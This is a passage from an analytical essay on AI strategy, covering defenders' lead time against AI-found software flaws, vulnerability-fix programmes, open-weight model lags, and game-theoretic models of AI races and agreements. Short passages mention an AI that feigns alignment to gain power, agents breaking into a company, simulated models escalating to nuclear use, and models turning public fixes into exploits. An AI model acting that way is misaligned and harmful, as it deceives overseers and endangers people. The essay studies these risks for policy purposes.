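Even if the technical work succeeds, Bowman leaves many of the questions about where to steer AI to others, because he defines alignment as narrowly as Martin and his co-authors do. He hopes to draw on an outside consensus about what counts as harmless behaviour, and on legitimate institutions for the largest decisions. Another commenter objected that this assumes the consensus and the institutions will be good enough. Power or skilful persuasion could corrupt the people in charge, or they might make philosophical mistakes about new questions. The commenter also noted that Bowman mentions wisdom only once, at the end of the list, and doesn't explain how to get it.

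In Bowman's defence, a company that decided these questions for everyone would be more worrying than one that declined to. Even so, if institutions are slow or captured when the handover comes, passing decisions to them could be legitimate and still go badly. He does include tools to help people make better decisions, but they come late and nobody knows how well they would work.

The commenter who raised the security problem proposed a different way to finish. Developers would aim for AIs about as capable as the best human experts, and trustworthy enough that people could defer to them even when nobody can check their answers. The world would then avoid building anything much smarter for several years, perhaps five or more. During that time, AI workers would make international agreements easier, for example by improving satellite monitoring of data centres, and would advise on what to do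 next. The United States and its allies would enforce the limit.

The advantage of this plan is that nobody has to align a vastly superhuman system in a hurry. But to defer to the AIs, people would need them to have good judgement on philosophical and political questions as well as not being treacherous, and would have to recognise that judgement without being able to check the answers. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the American government would be willing or able to enforce a worldwide limit, at least without using the new AI in ways the plan is meant to avoid. The proposal mixes strategies from the typology, developing TAI as cooperative development does and then imposing something like a moratorium on anything more advanced.

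### Can one company's plan illustrate a strategy for many?

If every frontier developer followed Bowman's plan for a single company, some of its goals would work better. Ten companies could support more independent judges than one, demonstrations of danger would be more convincing if several laboratories reproduced them, and everyone would benefit from stronger infrastructure. A pause would also hurt each company much less if its rivals paused too. The goal of staying near the frontier would work worse, because if every company tried to keep up with the others, the whole group would speed up.

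*The Checklist* therefore illustrates how a conscientious participant in cooperative development might behave. It doesn't show how the whole strategy would work, because it leaves out the rules that would let a developer behave conscientiously without losing ground to competitors. Bowman hoped that example and a well-written policy could create some of the pressure that such rules would, but the events of February 2026 suggest that they can't create enough.

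Anthropic's current policy describes the missing part more clearly than the checklist did. Its industry recommendations call for third parties to decide which frontier developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, and for countries to keep their standards similar to avoid a race to the bottom. This amounts to cooperative development, and Anthropic lists it among the measures it says it cannot carry out alone.

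## Can a lead in AI be turned into defence before dangerous capabilities spread?

Rules that favour careful developers are only useful if defenders can do enough with the time they gain. To protect against a new danger, defenders have to find a weakness, build a remedy and get people to adopt it. If these steps take F, B and A months, and the lead time is L months, the defence is ready in time when

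F + B + A < L

If defenders need more months to protect enough targets than attackers need to get the capability, the difference is how long attackers will have it while too few of their targets are protected.

Suppose a careful developer's new model can find security flaws in the software that hospitals use. Defenders need seven months to act on this: one to find a flaw, one to write a fix, and five to install the fix on most hospital computers. If malicious people get an equivalent model after six months, hospitals are vulnerable for one month; if they get it after four, for three. These numbers are invented, but in this example extra effort would help most with installation, because it takes the longest.

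| What defenders improve | Total time | Months of exposure, 6-month lead | Months of exposure, 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 months | 1 | 3 |
| They find the flaw twice as fast | 6.5 months | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| They find and fix the flaw instantly | 5 months | 0 | 1 |
| Hospitals adopt the fix twice as fast | 4.5 months | 0 | 0.5 |

Doubling the speed of adoption saves more time than making finding and fixing flaws instantaneous. Adoption usually takes longest because one team can find a flaw and another can fix it, but thousands of organisations then have to install the fix. Each may need to test it first, wait until it can safely switch a machine off, or replace a device that can't accept updates. AI speeds up finding and fixing flaws much more than it speeds up any part of adoption.

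### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a direct attempt to turn a lead into defence. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026, the company offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, instead of releasing it to the public. It also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

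In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the project's expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need tools this advanced. In October it opened a wider programme, with three levels of access, to security professionals who qualify.

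OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to offer less restricted access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security testing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI classifies this model as Critical, the highest cyber risk level in its framework, and offers it first to selected customers in the Daybreak Red tier.

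Even a company that publishes its models can give defenders a short head start. When the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

These schemes can protect people who never get access, because billions of them use software that a few hundred organisations write. But the fixes still have to reach them.

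### What defenders found and what they fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was also scanning over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

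May was too early to judge the backlog, since maintainers conventionally get 90 days before the finder of a flaw publishes it. But the backlog remained in the autumn. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from May, because they cover flaws of every severity and include flaws that other Claude models found.

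Outsiders have had trouble checking these numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Nearly five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's headline count of 421 fixes with its public ledger, which listed 202. He also found that, of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for a security vendor, but he used Anthropic's published data. Between his count and 2 November, Anthropic's totals rose by 11,813 possible flaws and 208 fixes, or about one fix for every 57 possible flaws added.

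None of these figures measures whether users have installed the fixes. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers have released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. Installation, probably the slowest step, is therefore the one with the least evidence.

Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it have done much better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 products in a month and found 75 flaws, all of which it fixed, as *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* reported.

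Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know about it. Mozilla argues that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so if defenders find them faster than programmers add new ones, they will eventually remove nearly all of them.

Later evidence makes this harder to accept as it stands. In November, after several generations of AI models had helped to secure Firefox, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Many of those now have fixes, so Firefox is probably safer than it was. But even after defenders fix every flaw that one generation of models can find, the next can find more, so they need enough lead time again whenever a much stronger model appears.

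Finding more flaws can also slow the adoption of fixes. In *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, Johannes Ullrich (2026) counted 622 vulnerabilities fixed in Microsoft's monthly release, and another 427 in the software underlying its browser. A hospital's technical staff can't ignore a release that large, but they may take longer to test it before installing it.

### When the fix reveals the flaw

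The inequality assumes that attackers can't do anything until they have a model as good as the defenders'. For software this is often wrong, because a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. An attacker who studies the fix needs less skill to find the flaw than the person who first discovered it.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, gave GLM-5.3 access to security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that the same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of spending, and that Mozilla closed the main gap on 27 October. Anthropic likewise found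 that its own models make the time between a fix and its installation much more dangerous.

This changes the result of the hospital example. Defenders publish their fix at the end of month two, and most hospitals install it by the end of month seven. If attackers with a weaker model can work out the flaw from the fix within days, hospitals are vulnerable for nearly five months, whether the lead is four months, six or sixty. A lead gives defenders time to find flaws and prepare fixes in private, but it may not protect anyone while the fixes are being installed.

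Defenders can respond by getting published fixes to users sooner and by withholding details of the flaws. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular fix, such as safer default settings and requiring a second proof of identity at login, which organisations can put in place before anyone finds a flaw.

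### How long is the lead?

The easiest lead to measure is that of closed models over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't monitor users, ban anyone or withdraw the model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests of general ability.

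Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag on cyber tasks in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test:

- In one, each model had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the leading closed models of February, a lag of four months.
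- In the other, each model had ten runs at a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, unlike a well-protected company's network. Ten runs can also miss a rare success, since a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing all ten.

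Other measurements are similar. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months in offensive cyber ability, using 291 tasks. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. These groups used different tests, so the figures can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

The lag may also be longer for the most dangerous skills. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of them. AISI warns that open-weight models may not make similar jumps after the usual lag. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 and found it far behind the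 leading American models on the hardest tasks. However, The Decoder reported that it helped with offensive work without refusing.

If a lag of four to seven months applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. By the time the shorter estimate had run out, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. A state could get a comparable model sooner by stealing one or building its own, so the open-weight lag is better seen as an upper limit on how long the lead could last.

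It is harder to tell whether attackers are already using what defenders failed to fix. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in late October that some people saw as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to become real. Disclosures show that people are finding flaws, which is partly what defenders want, and Lambert thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like a sign that the system is working. He also mentions a large suspected theft from a cryptocurrency exchange, but notes that the industry suffered such thefts long before AI could help thieves.

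### Does the attacker have the advantage?

Pessimists often argue that defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs only one success. If 99% of 10,000 hospitals install a fix, 100 remain vulnerable, and an AI agent can search for them continuously.

This is a strong argument that somebody will suffer an attack, but not that society will collapse. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker usually has to succeed against many targets or against one exceptionally important target, which may be much better protected. A complex attack also has many steps, and defenders may only have to stop one. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of success at each step and no retries, the whole attack succeeds about 19% of the time.

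The same arithmetic works against defenders as models improve. If the success rate at each step rises from 95% to 99%, the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 19% to 72%. In practice, attackers can often retry a failed step, which further raises their chance of success, but defenders can notice the failures and respond.

People also disagree about how well a defence can be copied. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used an open-weight model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, replies in the same article that criminals can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

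Software defences cost almost nothing to copy, as Delangue says, but the hospital's problem is installing them and keeping them up to date. On the evidence of 2026, defenders have the advantage where one well-funded organisation writes the software and delivers the updates, while attackers have it where volunteers maintain the code or thousands of owners have to act separately.

### Why biology takes longer

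Biological defences are much slower than software, as Covid-19 showed. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, nearly 11 months after the sequence appeared. Half the world's population had not received a dose until late 2021, about 22 months after the sequence appeared. A lead of four months, which Epoch AI measured for AI in general, would be about 18 months too short.

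Faster design would have saved little time, because trials, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all of it. AI may shorten those steps by planning better trials or running factories more efficiently, but researchers still have to wait to see how people's bodies respond.

Some protection doesn't require identifying the disease first. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and monitor wastewater before an outbreak, and companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures remove the first step of the inequality, but the others remain slow. Someone has to manufacture and store the masks and replace them when they expire, and screening protects people fully only if every supplier does it.

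Attackers also face physical limits in biology that they don't face in software. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Such advice can replace some missing expertise, but not practical skill, equipment or materials. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle how much the advice helps. AISI warns that its cyber tests don't measure how far open-weight models lag in other fields, so the lag in biology may not be the same four to seven months.

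In cybersecurity, a company can limit a model to its partners for some months while they fix the vulnerabilities they find with it, and then release it more widely. A few months of restriction would achieve little in biology, because there are no equivalent fixes for the human body. Governments would have to start building defences years before the dangerous capability arrives, and developers might have to keep that capability restricted until the defences are ready.

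### Filling the economy with trustworthy AI

Supporters of cooperative development also hope that aligned AI will take profitable work first, so that a misaligned system would earn less money to rent computers and pay people. Customers dislike replacing a system that works, and licensing or liability rules could keep untested AI out of sensitive jobs.

There is little direct evidence that a lead in AI can be turned into defence in time, and what exists suggests that arriving first isn't enough. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. If a trustworthy system is priced at $15 for work that a rival can do for $6, the rival can be sold at $10 and still make $4. The trustworthy system would have to match that price or offer something customers would pay more for. These were cyber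 tasks at advertised prices, and an open-weight model isn't necessarily misaligned, but the price difference gives customers a reason to choose the model with weaker safeguards.

A misaligned system could also make money from fraud or theft. Better security and policing would reduce that income, but competition from honest systems wouldn't, because they don't commit those crimes. And if a system only pretends to be aligned, as Karnofsky fears a patient one might, filling the economy with copies of it would give it the power the strategy was meant to deny it. The claim is therefore most convincing for systems that developers already have good reason to trust. The strategy adds little protection against an attacker who needs only one copy of a dangerous model and no income.

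### Could AI advice prevent a war?

The other claim is that AI advisers would help governments avoid conflict. In 1995, James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI would defeat nuclear deterrence, gave a well-known explanation of why states fight when a deal would spare them both the damage of a war. One reason is that they disagree about who would win.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects to gain 50 from fighting and B expects to gain 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. But if A puts its own chance at 80% and B puts A's chance at 40%, A will demand at least 70 and B will concede at most 50, so no deal is possible. An adviser that both sides trusted could prevent this war by bringing their estimates of A's chance within 20 percentage points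 of each other.

Some experiments suggest that AI can help people agree. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that people discussing divisive political questions in Britain generally preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators. But the same year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries and found that all five escalated conflicts, occasionally by using nuclear weapons. Those models are old, and they were making decisions rather than advising people. Still, the experiment supports keeping people in charge, as cooperative development requires.

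Governments in a real crisis would make the adviser's job harder. Each would have secrets about its forces and reasons to exaggerate their strength, so the two sides' advisers would be working from different information. Neither government would trust an adviser that the other had trained. Leaders might also ignore a forecast they didn't like, or ask the AI how to win instead of how to avoid fighting.

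Better forecasts also can't remove another of Fearon's reasons for war, which is that a state may be unable to promise convincingly that it won't use its future strength. If state A is about to gain a decisive lead in AI over state B, both may agree exactly on B's chances of winning a war today and on how much worse they will be next year. An accurate forecast would then give B a reason to attack now, unless A could make a promise that B had grounds to believe.

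## Why would rivals cooperate when each could gain by racing?

A promise between rivals is easier to believe when keeping it serves the interests of whoever made it. Supporters of cooperation on AI think that holding back often would. Their argument has four premises:

- Racing makes developers put less effort into safety.
- An accident with very powerful AI would harm everyone, including whoever caused it.
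- If the AI is safe, the winner isn't the only one who benefits.
- Rivals can make agreements that each has good reason to expect the other to keep.

If all four are true, rivals do better by holding back together than by racing together. But that doesn't settle how much one side could gain by racing while the other holds back, and a small game shows why the size of that gain matters so much.

### Two small games

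Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. Holding back means keeping to a common standard of safety, which may slow a developer without stopping it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the racer gets 3.

Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least two thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither developer wants to exploit the other, and each races only if it fears the other will.

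If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back for any possible p. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers race and get 2 each, although both could have had 4. Trust doesn't help, because racing is the better choice even for a developer that is certain its rival will hold back.

Which game a government faces depends on its beliefs about AI. It is in a stag hunt if it thinks racing is likely to end in disaster and winning alone offers little that a shared success would not. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it expects the winner to keep control of its AI and dominate everyone else for good. The two sides may hold different beliefs. If one has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, it will race, and a rival that knows this will race too, even if it would much rather cooperate.

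Companies and governments have different reasons to race. A company that causes a catastrophe can lose no more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to far larger harms, which pushes it towards the prisoner's dilemma. But a company can usually survive coming second, while some officials fear that a country that comes second would be at the winner's mercy.

### Five conditions for cooperation

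In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely. They use "cooperation" to mean that companies maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing in other ways, which is close to what cooperative development requires.

Let a be the payoff from mutual cooperation, b from cooperating alone, c from racing alone and d from mutual racing. Their condition for cooperating is

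p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

In a stag hunt, this means p must be greater than (d − b) / (a − c + d − b). The table shows how the stag hunt above changes when one payoff improves by one point.

| Condition | Meaning | Change | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side is more confident that the other will cooperate | p rises; payoffs stay the same | 2/3 |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | a rises from 4 to 5 | 1/2 |
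| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperator gains less | c falls from 3 to 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worse | d falls from 2 to 1 | 1/2 |

None of these one-point changes is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation first has to become worth more to a developer than racing while its rival cooperates, so either the gain from cooperating must rise or the gain from racing must fall. Fines and liability for damage can reduce what a racer gains, and customers who pay more for safe products reward developers that cooperate.

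Making a race more frightening doesn't have the same effect. Suppose racing alone is still worth 5, but mutual racing is now worth −1, less than the 0 for holding back alone. A developer should then hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to do the same. This is the game of chicken, and trust makes cooperation harder, because a developer that is confident its rival will hold back has a reason to race.

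Real developers also choose more than once. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is easier in repeated games, because a developer that cheats now can lose its rivals' cooperation later. Both trust and distrust can then build on themselves. The same authors add that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a game played once, which would remove much of this incentive to cooperate when the stakes were highest.

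### Does racing make AI less safe?

Companies in other industries race to market without abandoning safety. Drug makers gain a great deal by being first, and Askell and her co-authors think the most likely reason drugs remain acceptably safe is that regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and many of the people it harms may not be customers.

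Competition can even improve safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the supplier sometimes invested too little, because it wasn't fully paid for the benefits of its safety work. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position, so these results are only partly reassuring.

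Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. A company with lawyers and safety teams may behave differently from a volunteer in an experiment, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure in business, where a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

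*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this pressure. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

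A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind which of them builds a safe AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is easiest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n equally careful teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected payoff rises by ε × s × e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it won, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = µ/(e × n), or at full safety if that value is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

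The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1, which means that going from the lowest capability to the highest helps a rival in the race as much as going from full safety to none.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
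| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows its closest rival is just behind has a reason to neglect safety. The effect of adding teams depends on the circumstances. For example, when capability matters much more than risk-taking (µ = 4), enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because the winner is less likely to have weak capabilities when there are more teams.

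Cooperative development keeps several developers at the frontier, whereas in this model merging them would usually reduce the risk. The table shows that when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, five teams with half the enmity are still more likely to cause a disaster than two fully hostile teams. In a more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry's resources among more developers also shifts them towards speed. Supporters of cooperative development have to argue that avoiding a monopoly is worth the added risk, or that common rules can prevent most of it.

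The model leaves out such rules. Teams choose their safety once, face the same level of enmity from everyone, and can't negotiate, inspect one another or punish cheating. Somebody always builds the AI, so a joint halt isn't possible. The warning about information therefore applies most strongly to a race without an agreement. If rivals have agreed to hold back, they find out whether the agreement is working by learning about one another's progress.

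### When danger doesn't deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) concluded that even the risk of an accident that would ruin all rivals gives a country no reason to hold back if it expects its rival to deploy dangerous AI anyway. The country would suffer any disaster whether it came first or second, so the disaster makes no difference to whether coming first is better.

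*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) defines the payoffs in terms of the prize V, the loser's share S of that prize, the probability π that the AI is safe, the damage D if it isn't, and the winner's development cost I.

- The winner gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The loser gets SπV − (1 − π)D.

The cost of a disaster doesn't change the advantage of winning the race, because both sides bear it equally. Suppose the AI is 80% likely to be safe, a disaster costs each side 100, and the winner spends 8 on development and gets a prize of 20 if the AI is safe. The winner's expected payoff is −12 and the loser's is −20, so each side would rather win, although both expect to be worse off than if nobody had built the AI. If a disaster costs each side 200, the expected payoffs fall to −32 and −40, but winning is still better by 8.

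Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible disaster gets worse. He also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because they leave the winner's advantage intact. He proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. In the example above, coming second would be better than coming first if the loser received more than a quarter of the prize. He also proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, although no one could enforce this after an extinction.

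*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that choose at the same time between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Cooperation can be stable if the perceived downsides of accelerating outweigh the advantage of coming first. Even then it isn't guaranteed, because each country may still accelerate if it expects the other to. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

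These results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about what each side expects its own restraint to achieve. Abraham and her co-authors study a choice made before the race begins, when both countries can avoid the danger by choosing the slower pace. Tan's players are already racing, and each assumes that the other will deploy. A country is therefore discouraged from racing by the danger only if it believes that holding back would make a disaster less likely. An agreement can create that belief, which is a reason to make one before the race nears its end.

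In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and both companies face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that research. At low risk, the companies race. At intermediate risk, either racing or keeping pace with safety research can be stable. At high risk, keeping pace is stable but racing is not.

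Their formula shows roughly how high the risk must be for both companies to benefit from holding back. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. Slowing AI development to match safety research would reduce profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, so both companies would be better off slowing down if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. This example assumes that the companies care only about profits and expect a disaster to end them. Executives who also cared about everyone else would slow down even at a lower risk.

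### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Askell and her co-authors note that later entrants to a market often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' mistakes. The main objection to applying this to advanced AI is that a winner might not leave anyone else a chance to catch up. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a commentator who takes this view: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

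Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and they base their warnings about war, loss of control and damage to democracy on that assumption. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before that happened. The AI would have to improve extremely quickly to give any state such an advantage, and people are most likely to lose control of it when it is improving quickly. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Winning the race could therefore destroy the security and form of government that the country was racing to protect.

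They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These figures assume the table's payoffs are read in the order that fits their text. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if the chance that the other will too is above one ninth, so even fairly weak evidence of the other's restraint could be enough.

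That conclusion depends heavily on racing alone being worth only 2. A government that is confident it can control superintelligence, avoid a war and keep its own leaders in check might value racing alone at 11, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against someone who wants to race because superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful but ignores the other implications of that power. It is weaker against a government that wants a moderate technological lead, which they say can be pursued without racing to superintelligence.

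They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States doesn't build it, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers that as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. Building therefore carries the smaller risk. Assuming nothing else changed, an agreement would change the decision only if it reduced the chance that China would build superintelligence below 10%.

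### The case against trust

A rival can sign an agreement and secretly continue development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with illustrative numbers, assuming that the leading country stops while a follower six months behind keeps going. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. The leader can therefore pause alone for a while, but not indefinitely.

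If both countries pause but keep acquiring chips, a follower that cheats later will catch up faster than it could have at the beginning. After two years, it needs only 5.7 months. In Gan's main example, an agreement is worth keeping only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is true until about month 19. If the follower begins with as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months. Cheaper monitoring would make the agreement last longer, as would safety research that both sides carry out and can verify.

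Katzke and Futerman expect less temptation to cheat because they treat the race as a stag hunt, in which each side does better by keeping a mutual agreement than by racing alone. Gan assumes that a secret advance would still be attractive. Observing governments during the pause can't settle this disagreement, because a government waiting for a chance to cheat would behave just like one that didn't want to cheat.

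Secrecy inside companies causes a similar problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could respond only by taking more or fewer risks, while the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use information to slow down together or to retaliate.

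Slowing down could also give the lead to someone less careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes four situations for two states. If both fear uncontrolled superintelligence enough, both pause. If both fear it too little, they race, especially when they are nearly equal. Between these extremes, they may both prefer a mutual pause but need to trust each other. In the fourth situation, "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the follower sees a chance to overtake it and races.

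The leader's caution could make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. Under that assumption, Gan found that two ways of slowing the leading country made it less likely to cause a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one. Both slowed the leader late in takeoff, when the follower could catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Careful developers therefore need to know how their rivals will respond before they can tell whether slowing down would reduce the risk.

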